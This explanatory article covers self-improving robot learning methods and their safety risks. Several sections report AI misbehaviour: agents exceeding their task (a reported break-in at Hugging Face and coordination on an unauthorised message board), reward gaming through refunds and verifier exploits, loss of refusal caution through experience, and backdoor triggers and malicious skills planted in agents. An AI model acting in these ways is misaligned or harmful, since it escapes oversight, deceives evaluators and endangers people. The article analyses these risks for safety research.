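Most of these figures come from training on both the robot's own experience and expert corrections, but two experiments used no corrections. In the first, robots folded T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Their success rate was already high, but by the end they folded about 50% more items per hour. The second experiment counted a shirt as folded only if its collar faced up, and used a starting position from which the original policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of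 the time. A robot can therefore unlearn a specific mistake from labelled attempts alone, although it takes hundreds of them.

With RECAP, more data did not always help immediately. In box assembly, where each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with expert help, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. People also had to label the outcomes and reset the scene throughout, so much of the practice still depends on human staff even though RECAP automates the learning.

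### Finding the movement that would have worked

RECAP learns from movements that the robot or an expert has already made. If neither has found a good way to grip the bottle, relabelling the data won't produce one. PLD searches for better movements by trial, and DGAC by prediction.

PLD stands for "probe, learn, distill". Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, freeze the VLA and train a small extra network that adjusts its movements. (Wenli Xiao, the first author, also led the work on ENPIRE.) The command sent to the robot is

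ā = a_b + a_δ

where a_b is the VLA's proposed movement and a_δ is the adjustment, which can't exceed a set size. The VLA might bring the gripper to the neck of the bottle, and the small network might learn to lower it by a few centimetres. It learns this by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the VLA already makes a reasonable attempt, the search starts near a solution.

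PLD then transfers this skill to the VLA by training it on recordings of successful trials. In each trial, the original VLA runs alone for a random number of steps, often making mistakes, before the small network takes over. The recordings therefore show how to recover from the VLA's own typical errors. Recordings of the adjusted policy working perfectly from start to finish would be narrower training data, because they would contain no mistakes to recover from.

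An experiment with a real Franka arm compared three versions of the same VLA, further trained on data from PLD, from a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't build on the VLA, or from people. All three inserted a peg in 30 out of 30 trials. When picking up a cube, the version trained on PLD data again succeeded 30 times, while the version trained on the other method's data succeeded 16 times and the one trained on human data 10 times. The two weaker versions often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. Their training data had no examples of this situation, while the PLD data showed the robot moving the cube out of the corner before gripping it.

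In simulation, PLD raised the average success rate of OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, from 91.8% to 99.2% on three groups of LIBERO tasks. On SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, the average rose from 71.8% to 96.6%. The paper claims gains of over 50% there, but only one of the four tasks improved by that much. Human demonstrations still worked better than PLD data when the VLA had to combine short skills into longer tasks.

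DGAC starts from a recorded failure and works out a better movement without trying the alternatives on the robot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, train three networks on videos of people handling objects and then adapt them to the robot. One proposes movements, one predicts what the scene will look like after a movement, and one estimates how close a scene is to success. For each failed moment, the method does the following:

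1. It searches successful recordings for a moment at a similar stage of the task that also looks similar. If nothing is close enough, it makes no correction.
2. It generates several candidate movements that suit the current scene but lean towards what worked in the successful recording.
3. It predicts the scene that would follow each candidate and scores the result.
4. It saves the highest-scoring candidate as the movement the policy should have made, and the policy trains on it.

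Copying the successful movement exactly could fail because the objects are in slightly different places, and sampling only from the current policy could repeat its mistake. DGAC combines the two, but the quality of its training targets depends on how accurate the underlying predictions are. When the researchers had the robot carry out some of the corrections directly, it was able to recover from failures. But they say that finding a similar success doesn't guarantee that the robot can recover from a particular failure.

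Across seven real tasks on two kinds of robot, average success rose from 40% for a policy trained only on demonstrations to 81%. The project page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares methods on five of the tasks. DGAC reached 85.3% and RECAP 61.3%, but this version of RECAP lacked human corrections, a central part of the original method. The comparison therefore covers only performance without an expert and doesn't rank the complete systems. DGAC also raised the success rate of π0.5, a VLA already trained on large amounts of robot data, from 62.7% to 88.0%.

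### Who resets the table?

A robot can't practise unattended if a person has to put the objects back after every attempt. A person or a program also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these manual resets by letting each attempt set up the next. For example, after the robot puts a cube in a bowl, it can practise taking the cube out. A vision-language model identifies which tasks from a fixed list are possible given the current state of the table.

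The system, FIND, then favours the tasks the robot does badly. Each task has the weight

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum that keeps mastered tasks in rotation. A task with 5 recent successes has a weight of 0.75 and one with 15 has a weight of 0.25, so the robot is three times as likely to practise the first if both are possible. After each attempt, the vision-language model compares images from before and after to decide whether it succeeded. This verdict also serves as the reward for a small correcting network like the one in PLD.

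Success on eight real tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In a typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and people stepped in 30 times to restore the scene, or about once every 15 attempts. People chose the tasks and specified which ones were possible in which scenes, but gave no reward labels during the run. The robot could already do every task some of the time.

FIND chooses what to practise, but people still choose the learning method. In *AdaRSI* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 can either improve the harness or collect demonstrations and train a specialist policy. On two tasks with unfamiliar objects or positions, changing the harness without any retraining raised success to 100%, from 65% on one and 50% on the other. On a third task, with a small toy goblet, the robot succeeded only 50% of the time with the harness alone. The agent then collected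 demonstrations of the grasp and trained a specialist, which raised success to 80%. That is only three more successes in ten trials, so it is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

### Agents that rewrite the training recipe

ENPIRE gives coding agents much more freedom. Xiao and colleagues tested it in June 2026 on four real tasks, using stations with two robot arms each:

- Push-T: push a T-shaped block into a marked position without gripping it.
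- Pin insertion: put pins into 4 mm holes in a box.
- GPU insertion: seat a graphics card in a narrow slot on a motherboard.
- Zip-tie cutting: pick up scissors and cut the tail off a plastic tie.

In the first of two stages, an agent builds the reset routine, success check and safety limits with human feedback. The reset routine often returns the robot to just before the hardest part of the task, for example with the pin already held over the hole, so the robot spends its practice time on that part.

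To set up the success check, people record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the check must be. For pin insertion, an agent built a check that combined the camera's view of the pin, the depth of the gripper and the measured force. For zip ties, it used two camera views, because from one angle the strap can appear to pass through the head of the tie when it doesn't. The agents can't alter these checks later.

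In the second stage, people leave the work to the agent. It reads research papers, forms an idea, edits the training code, trains a policy, runs it on the robot and studies the recordings. It can choose imitation of demonstrations, reinforcement learning, a written control program, or a mixture. It is instructed to aim for 50 successes in a row. The researchers gave it a working training system based on PLD to start from.

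With several robots, each station has its own agent. The agents work on separate branches of a shared Git repository, where they can read each other's results and copy changes that worked. In one pin-insertion run, the agents listed at least 76 ideas, but most of the progress came from a few of them. The best idea was to keep the policy close to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, which added 10.8 percentage points to the team's average success rate. A later change to the batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, added only 0.9 points. The agents were combining and tuning known methods, which is also much of a robotics engineer's work.

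More robots shortened the work, but with diminishing returns:

| Task | One robot | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours |
| Pin insertion | more than 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes |

Eight robots working for two hours use 16 robot-hours, about three times as many as one robot working for five hours. The larger team's agents spent more time reading each other's work and less time running their robots, and total token use rose much faster than the time fell. A laboratory that already owns eight stations saves time but uses more robot-hours and pays higher model fees.

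Experience from one task also helped with another. After pin insertion, the agents summarized what they had learned. New agents given this summary, but not the old recordings or trained networks, reached a high success rate on the GPU task. Agents also found ways to combine programs with VLAs. In simulation, one agent used detection and motion planning to place the gripper above an object before grasping it, and the same approach later worked with the real scissors.

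The agents were less reliable when they had to write a control program for Push-T on a real robot. Xiao and colleagues compared Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. Friction and contact vary from one push to the next on a real table, so it is hard to tell whether a better result came from an agent's new code or from luck. The researchers then encouraged agents to combine programs with trained policies.

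### What 99% success means here

ENPIRE's best-known result is a 99% success rate on real tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. The robot gets up to eight tries within each attempt, and the attempt counts as a success if any of them works.

If the tries were independent and each had the same chance p of success, 99% overall would require

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99

which gives p ≈ 0.44. A robot that usually misses the hole on any given try could therefore still score 99%.

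Xiao and colleagues say that their robot's tries aren't independent, because each retry follows a failure that the policy has observed. The 44% is therefore not an estimate of the robot's first-try success rate. If the policy adjusts after a miss, later tries may be better than the first, and the first-try rate could be lower than 44%. If some misses leave the pin in a worse position, or have a cause that persists, the first-try rate would have to be higher than 44% to give the same overall success rate.

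The researchers chose this measure because they consider recovering from a miss part of the skill. That makes sense for pins, where a miss delays the robot by a few seconds. A robot cutting a cable or pouring hot coffee may not get a second try, and the 99% figure doesn't show how often its first try would succeed.

### ENPIRE's safety arrangements

The robots run without people watching each movement, so Xiao and colleagues rely on several fixed protections:

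- Limits on the robot's positions and movements are set in the first stage. If the robot crosses one, the attempt ends at once, counts as a failure and triggers a reset.
- The gripper closes with a limited force instead of driving to a fixed width. After a bad contact, it should stall and not damage itself, the part or the fixture.
- People keep a set of labelled examples for testing the success check. The agent can't train on this set or change how the score is calculated.
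- Each agent works in a sandbox, a restricted software environment, limited to one code repository. It sends commands to the robot through a local server.

The agent runs in a sandbox with permission prompts switched off, so it can run commands without asking a person each time. It also has unrestricted internet access.

Xiao and colleagues describe the success check's test set as held-out, but it is not fully independent. The agent may study the cases its check gets wrong and adjust the check until it judges them correctly, even without training on them. A fresh set of recordings would better show how accurate the check is on new attempts. This accuracy matters because every later policy is trained to satisfy the check, and a policy can learn to exploit its flaws.

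The physical limits only keep the robot within a chosen range and protect the equipment from excessive grip force. They don't screen out bad training methods, and no person has to approve a new method before it runs on the arm. The range limit is described as ending an attempt once the robot has broken it, whereas a safety filter replaces an unsafe command before it reaches the motors.

### Practising in simulation first

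Practice in simulation avoids wear on the robot and most of the danger, but what the system learns may not work on the real machine. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RPG, a system that practices only in simulation and is frozen before it controls a real arm. RPG changes its skill library and its system prompt (the standing instructions to the language model) but no model weights, so it resembles ASPIRE more than the retraining methods above.

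An agent builds the practice tasks from videos and descriptions in a dataset of 193 robot tasks. The practice tasks only approximate the real scenes. For example, a video of someone rolling towels became a task of folding a towel once, and one about organising sunglasses became closing a case with the glasses already inside. The agent writes a success check for each task, people review it, and the tasks and checks then stay fixed.

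In each of RPG's 15 rounds, the robot's agent tries 22 tasks from camera images. A second agent, using the same language model and skills, tries them with exact object positions from the simulator. If the second agent succeeds where the first fails, the problem is probably in how the first perceives the scene or chooses skills. If both fail, a shared skill may be broken. A third agent studies the recordings, and a fourth proposes a repair. RPG considers a repair only if average success rises and no task loses more than one success out of five. It then merges the best repairs and tests the combination the same way.

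One repair was to the lifting skill. The old version commanded the arm to rise 6 cm and reported that it had, although the arm rose only 4.6–5.1 cm. The new version measures how far the arm has moved and checks that it is still holding the object. In the test scenes, 12 of 13 lifts failed before the repair and all 11 succeeded afterwards.

On starting positions not used in practice, success rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95.0% after the fifteenth. ASPIRE scored 75.5% on the same tasks. The largest jump, from 43.2% to 73.6%, came in a round that changed only the system prompt. The new prompt instructed the agent to act on its current estimate instead of repeatedly asking for another look. All these figures come from a single run of the improvement process, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs.

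For the real robot, the researchers calibrated the coordinates and adjusted for the shape of the gripper. They didn't tune the system for individual objects or tasks. The frozen system then succeeded in all 30 trials:

| Real task | CaP-Agent0 with Gemini 3.8 Flash | CaP-Agent0 with GPT-6 Astra Pro | RPG with Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put ball in drawer and close it | 3/10 | 4/10 | 10/10 |
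| Fold towel | 0/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| Pass bowl between hands | 0/10 | 1/10 | 10/10 |

All three systems had the same calibration and could retry within a trial, but nobody could help them or reset the scene. The skills and instructions therefore carried over well to these three tasks. It is less clear how much of the real-world success came from practice, because the researchers compared RPG with another system rather than with RPG before practice.

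RPG folded the towel in 3 of 10 simulated tests and in all 10 real ones, but the higher real score doesn't mean that the robot folds better outside the simulator, because the tests used different rules. In simulation, the corners had to line up within 5 cm and the folded layer had to meet height limits, while the real towel needed only roughly the right area and roughly parallel sides. Wang and colleagues say that they didn't try to make the two tests equally difficult.

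## What can go wrong when a robot changes its own behaviour?

Restoring a robot's earlier program doesn't undo physical damage. When RPG misfolded a towel in simulation, the simulator could put the towel back exactly as it had been, but if a real arm cracks a glass, the glass stays broken. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, notes that a single wrong action can damage the hardware and that every real test takes physical time. Practice also wears out the machine. If the rubber on the gripper becomes smooth, a grip that passed its test in March may slip in June, although nobody has changed the code. The robot may also injure someone standing within reach when it tries something new.

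These conditions make five kinds of failure more serious than in ordinary software. The evidence for these failures comes mostly from simulation and software agents. Two of the experiments below used real robots, but neither robot was improving itself at the time.

### Finishing the task by unsafe means

A self-improvement loop that keeps whichever behaviour completes the task most often may keep a dangerous one. In ASPIRE, Claude Opus 5.5 got a book under a low shelf by knocking it flat and pushing it. This does little harm to a book, but if success is judged only by the object's final position, doing the same to a laptop would also count as a success.

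Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, scored safety and success separately for seven robot policies in simulation. They used 50 household tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with 50 rollouts per task for each policy they tested there. Ten safety rules, informed by American guidance on workplace hazards and food hygiene, covered matters such as collisions, spills and reaching into a half-open drawer. The researchers wrote the rules in temporal logic, which can express what must hold over a stretch of time. The rule for a stable grasp is

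□( grasped → ( stable U released ) )

where □ means "at every moment", → means "if so, then", and U means "until". Whenever the robot holds an object, its grip must stay stable until it lets go. A bottle that slips out of the gripper and happens to land in the bin breaks this rule, even though it ends up in the right place.

A policy that takes more actions has more chances to break a rule, so Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied. If a robot grasps ten objects and its grip becomes unstable twice, its violation rate for the grip stability rule is 0.2.

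On LIBERO, policies that succeeded more often broke fewer rules per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, which has more complex tasks, more successful policies tended to break more rules per opportunity, with a correlation of +0.66. The RoboCasa365 figure comes from only five policies and isn't statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the paper's statement that the most capable policies are often the least safe. Still, a higher success rate on these household tasks did not guarantee safer behaviour. Violations per opportunity also rose with task length, from about 0.03 on the shortest RoboCasa365 tasks to about 0.075 on the longest.

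Depending on the policy, robots broke rules 1.7 to 7 times as often per opportunity in failed attempts as in successful ones. This is a good reason to think self-improvement could make robots safer, because a robot that stops dropping bottles also stops breaking them. The exception is when the unsafe method is the one that works. In plating and serving tasks, successful attempts had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with about 0.06 for all attempts. These averages combine several policies, so the difference may partly reflect which policies were good at plating. If it also holds within a single policy, a robot trained on its own successes in these tasks would be learning from its riskier attempts.

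Huang and colleagues suggest adding the safety scores to the training signal, so that a policy would lose reward for completing a task unsafely. Their rules currently depend on exact positions and contacts from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors and would sometimes be wrong.

### Losing caution through experience

An agent can also become less cautious while learning from harmless work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such unintended changes misevolution. They tested software agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found that safety declined in all four cases.

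In one of the memory experiments, a coding agent built on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its instructions, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful programs, down from 99.4% before. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The change can also come suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved consistently for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to use refunds to get good ratings. A robot praised for one hurried handover might likewise start hurrying handovers to get praise.

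Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same pattern in simulated households. Seven language models with fixed weights used written experience from harmless chores, then received harmful household instructions. All seven carried out more of these instructions than they had without the experience, with increases of 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points.

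In a second experiment, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked. Because a longer prompt can itself change how a model behaves, the researchers replaced the experience with extra general instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful household instructions that succeeded.

| Language model | Before learning | With extra instructions of equal length | With experience from chores |
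|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

Longer prompts alone had little effect, so most of the rise came from the content of the experience. Notes from successful chores describe how to complete them and seldom mention when to stop.

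Part of the apparent loss of caution was a gain in ability. Zhao and colleagues examined the household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that in 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the experience had mainly helped the agent write its answer in the required format. Before that, the agent had been harmless because it couldn't complete the task.

A robot may fail to complete a dangerous task because it is cautious or because it lacks the skill. To tell these apart, *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs safe and dangerous tasks that need the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a cooktop. The researchers trained four VLAs on demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the VLAs got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers separately counted near misses, in which the robot made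 the dangerous movement but dropped the object.

The same problem appeared when Chen and colleagues ran the VLA π0 on a real Franka arm. This is the closest to a test on a self-improving robot, but the VLAs had learned from supplied demonstrations rather than their own trials. Training only on successes seems to teach a VLA how to move but not when to refuse, so these VLAs may have had little caution to lose.

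Developers can try to train or prompt the caution back in. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) describes software agents that became more willing to run harmful web searches after reinforcement learning. A penalty during training restored their original level of safety without making their answers less accurate. Other repairs have worked only partly:

- Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. It then refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but still far below the original 99.4%.
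- Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks. Unsafe behaviour fell, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks.
- In HazardArena, VLAs trained on examples of refusal fell back on surface cues when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

Tests of whether such a repair has worked should include images as well as text. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a small model on harmful data. It scored about 71 for misalignment on tests with images, but only 41 on text alone.

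Most of these experiments test whether an agent will carry out a dangerous instruction. An arm that is given only packing orders will receive fewer such instructions. But an instruction can be dangerous without being malicious, such as a careless request to put something on the cooktop.

### Spreading a faulty skill

Once a faulty skill is in a skill library, other programs and robots can reuse it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, treats the library as part of the agent's state, because each edit changes what later agents read and therefore what they do. In a small example from simulation, one error in RPG's lifting skill spoiled nearly every lift that used it.

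Sharing skills also makes failures happen together. Suppose each newly written skill has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault. If 100 robots each write their own version, one of them will have a fault on average. If all 100 copy a single version, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all do. The average number of faulty robots is the same, but if the shared version is faulty, there is no fault-free robot to take over.

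A skill can also be safe for the task it was made for but unsafe for another. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a tool for removing names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. A robot could make a similar mistake by picking up an open cup of hot coffee with the grip it uses for closed bottles.

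Shao and colleagues also tested agents on 25 pairs of software tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could build a tool, and in the second it could reuse that tool where security mattered. Across eight language models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent left out a necessary check when using a sound tool. The researchers built each pair around a known type of weakness, so 65.5% is not an estimate of how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work.

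Skills that agents generate themselves don't always help, even when they are harmless. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark of software agents in which skills curated by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered it by 1.3. ASPIRE's library, however, did much better on unfamiliar robot tasks. How often agents use a skill is also a poor guide to its value. In a benchmark Li describes, frequent use didn't necessarily bring much benefit.

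Passing skills between different kinds of robot can also cause problems. NHPR's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (2026) describes robot arms at EPFL, a Swiss engineering school, that learned to toss a ball into a container by watching a person and could pass the skill to other robots. The method gives each robot information about how its own body can move safely. That helps when two arms differ in reach or joints, but it wouldn't help a robot detect that the object it is handling this time is made of glass.

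The same sharing can also spread repairs. RPG's agents had to correct the lifting skill only once for later lifts to succeed. Li's survey covers records of where each skill came from and ways to restore an earlier version. Both can stop a faulty skill from doing more damage, but only if somebody notices the fault.

### Planting a malicious skill or instruction

Someone may also add a harmful skill on purpose. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace for software agents. The skills stole access keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

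Agents that look for outside code to extend their abilities are especially vulnerable to malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six language models to turn them into tools. The model that refused most often rejected only 7.3% of the samples, or 69% when explicitly told to check whether the project was safe. Malicious code may also stay inactive during testing, so a skill that contains it could still complete all its practice tasks correctly.

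An attack can also start from skill files or training data rather than code. Li cites research in which hidden instructions reached agents through skill files, because the agents highly trusted those files. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes attacks in which someone plants malicious behaviour by submitting poisoned training data to a service that adapts models. This doesn't require access to the whole model. A company that retrains its robots on recordings from many customers would therefore have to protect the recordings as well as the software.

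DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that researchers at Binghamton University planted a hidden trigger in the language model that planned the actions of a physical fruit-slicing robot. When the trigger was present, the robot cut a model of a human hand. The researchers also developed a defence that uses a language model, which they say could catch such an attack before the robot acts. The experiment shows that a corrupted plan can lead to a dangerous physical movement, but it did not test how easily a malicious skill could enter a self-improving system, because the robot hadn't taught itself anything.

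All these attacks require access to the system, so a laboratory that writes its own skills, controls its training data and blocks outside downloads is much harder to attack. But this isolation also cuts agents off from useful code and research. ENPIRE's agents run in a sandbox but have unrestricted internet access.

### Acting outside the assigned task

An agent may also exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

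Part of this risk carries over to a robot station, because the coding agent there may have access to files, a network and other people's code, whatever the arm is doing. If several stations share a network with weak access controls, an agent might send commands to another station's robot. It might also find that it can raise its score by accessing the scoring code.

Other parts carry over less well. An arm bolted to a table can't copy itself or act beyond its reach, and its movements take time, which gives a person or a monitor some chance to stop it. Breaking into computers is also much closer to a cybersecurity test than to putting pins into holes, so the agents' behaviour in that test can't be used to estimate how often a manipulation agent would overstep.

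A robot that changes its own behaviour may also gain physical abilities beyond its original design scope, a risk that the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) raises for self-evolving agents. Suppose someone approves a robot for clearing tables, and it later learns to open drawers. It can now reach the kitchen knives, which the person had no reason to consider when approving it. This example is hypothetical, and the incident METR investigated involved no robots. The most direct precaution is to give the robot access only to what its task requires and to store those permissions where it can't edit them.

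### Accidents so far and what researchers expect

None of the studies above documents an injury, or damage in ordinary use, caused by a self-improving arm. The Binghamton robot cut only a model hand, in a planned experiment. The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that these arms are safe, because most are research prototypes that have spent little time in homes or on production lines. Calculating an accident rate would require records of operating hours, accidents and near misses, and of which version of its skills the robot was using each time.

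Robert Platt of Northeastern University told NHPR that the Swiss work was a breakthrough and could be a turning point. He was reluctant to predict when household robots would become common, noting how suddenly large language models had arrived. Robots that learn could also be safer as well as more convenient, because a robot that can't adapt may keep repeating a dangerous mistake. Sthithpragya Gupta, one of the Swiss researchers, gives the example of a robot that plays a perfect backhand until the light changes or its opponent moves.

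Shiqi Zhang, a computer scientist on the Binghamton team, said in a statement quoted by DeGeurin that "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots". Susan Schneider, who studies artificial intelligence at Florida Atlantic University, worries that people could turn later versions of the Swiss technology into weapons. Gupta wants rules "really soon" on who may operate a robot and how.

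## Why is it hard to check a skill that the agent has just made?

Suppose a company approves the bottle-packing arm on Monday, after testing every skill in its library. On Wednesday night, after a run of failures, the coding agent writes a new skill for gripping wet bottles, which Monday's tests couldn't cover. Somebody now has to show that it does its task and breaks no safety rule, even in situations where the robot hasn't tried it. In symbols, the check has to establish that

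P( skill s fails or breaks a rule in situation x ) ≤ δ

Here x stands for any situation the robot may meet at work, including the objects, their positions, the lighting and the people present, and δ is the highest failure rate the company will accept. The company might accept 1% for dropping bottles and far less for hitting someone's hand.

Makers of ordinary machines have the same problem, but they can spend months testing one fixed design. A self-improving robot may have a new version of a skill within hours, and the agent that wrote the skill often helps produce the evidence used to check it.

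### What fifty successes in a row can show

If a skill fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes and no failures, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a streak less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a new skill succeeds in all 50 test trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 5.8%. An arm that packs 1,000 bottles a day could pass this test and still drop about 58 of them daily.

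| Successes in a row, no failures | Failure rates still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 25.9% |
| 50 | up to 5.8% |
| 300 | up to 1% |
| 2,995 | up to 0.1% |
| 29,956 | up to 0.01% |

To show that a skill's failure rate is below a given limit, a tester needs roughly three divided by that limit in attempts, all without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 attempts, or 50 hours of robot time at one attempt a minute. If one attempt fails, the tester needs about 4,700 attempts in total to show the same limit.

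Xiao and colleagues also gave ENPIRE's agents the goal of 50 successes in a row, but they used it as a training target and didn't present it as proof of safety. Such a streak would be weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the formula assumes a single test of a fixed length. A policy that fails 5% of the time has only a 7.7% chance of passing one such test, but if it keeps going, it will produce a streak of 50 after about 240 attempts on average. Choosing among versions also weakens the evidence. If an agent tests twenty versions that all fail 5% of the time, there is an 80% chance that at least one succeeds on its first 50 attempts. ENPIRE also allows up to eight tries per attempt, so the 5.8% would apply to failing all eight tries.

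Statistical methods can deal with some of this. Wan and colleagues point to trials that fix the number of rollouts in advance, and to tests that stay valid even if the tester decides during the trial when to stop. Neither helps with situations that the test left out. For example, fifty successes with dry bottles under laboratory lights put no bound on how often the robot will fail with wet bottles in a dim warehouse.

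Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but the tester then has to know how far the simulator differs from the real robot. SureSim, a method Wan and colleagues describe, pairs a small number of real trials with simulated ones and shifts the overall simulated result by the average difference between them. If the skill succeeds in 95% of simulated trials, and the real robot does 10 percentage points worse on the paired trials, the corrected estimate is 85%. SureSim was evaluated on a single frozen policy. By Wan and colleagues' reasoning, a retrained policy would need a new correction, which means more real trials after each revision.

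### Who judges the trials?

The formula also holds only if the verifier catches every failure. If it passes half of all failed attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 11.6% after fifty passes, twice the earlier limit. If the verifier always misses one kind of failure, such as a fine crack in the glass, no number of trials will reveal it.

*No Free Checker* (Wan et al.) sorts about 150 verifiers into four families by where the judgment comes from, and compares the families on availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often a developer can ask for one. Credibility is how much we can infer about the task from a high score.

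| Source of the verdict | Example | Availability | What limits its credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A person watches a rollout and says whether it worked | Low, because each verdict takes human time | People can be subjective or inconsistent |
| Rules and formal conditions | A program tests whether the bottle's position is inside the bin | High once the positions are known | The rule must match the task, and the positions must be right |
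| Learned or pretrained models | A vision-language model scores a video | High, across many tasks | The model may judge badly outside its training data |
| Signals inside the robot's own models | The VLA's uncertainty about its next movement | Highest, because the robot already computes them | They describe the model and only indirectly the task |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the more available a signal is, the less credible it is. The last family shows why, since a vision-language-action (VLA) model that has gripped bottles by the neck a thousand times may assign high confidence to that grip even though it is a bad one.

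The pattern has exceptions. In a simulator, a rule about the bottle's position is both easy to run and reliable, because the simulator has the exact position. On a real table, the same rule depends on a camera's estimate of that position. The survey compares published systems without measuring credibility on a common scale, so its conclusion describes a trade-off that developers usually face rather than a law.

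A pretrained vision-language model can judge a new skill without anyone writing a rule for it, but its scores can be inaccurate. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 episodes from real robots. Each model scored a video of the episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the paper compared these scores with ones that people had verified. GPT-5 mini did best among the general-purpose models, with an average error of 0.69 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by an average of 0.91.

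Errors varied widely around these averages. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of recordings and 1.37 on another. The averages also don't separate harmless mistakes, such as giving 4 to a perfect attempt, from harmful ones. Wan and colleagues note that the leading models in this work made errors people would easily avoid, including counting a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

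Lee and colleagues then tested how much these errors matter by training a real robot arm with three judges: a person, a model they had trained on scored robot videos, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

| Judge during training | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

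Each figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences could be luck. The gap between the person and the Gemini model is too large to be luck on both tasks. With the weaker judge, the robot barely learned to move the monkey.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the verdict is for. Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses:

- When developers use verdicts to select training examples, a wrong pass means the policy trains on a failure.
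- When they use them to rank policies or actions, the wrong version may go into use.
- When verdicts serve as a training reward, the policy may learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the task.
- When a verdict decides whether a movement may go ahead, a mistake can damage the hardware.

When a verifier is used to select or rank candidates, the candidates usually come from a process that had no access to its scores, so its occasional errors average out. Verifiers used for rewards or runtime checks must be much more reliable, because training can lead a policy straight to a rare verifier error. An admission test, which a skill must pass before it enters the library, resembles ranking, but an agent that revises and resubmits each rejected skill is also searching for something that passes.

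### Why practice finds the verifier's mistakes

A bottle standing on the table in front of the bin can also pass the rule for the bottle task, because its outline can fall inside the bin's in the camera image. If ten of 1,000 ordinary failures look like this, the rule judges 99% of them correctly.

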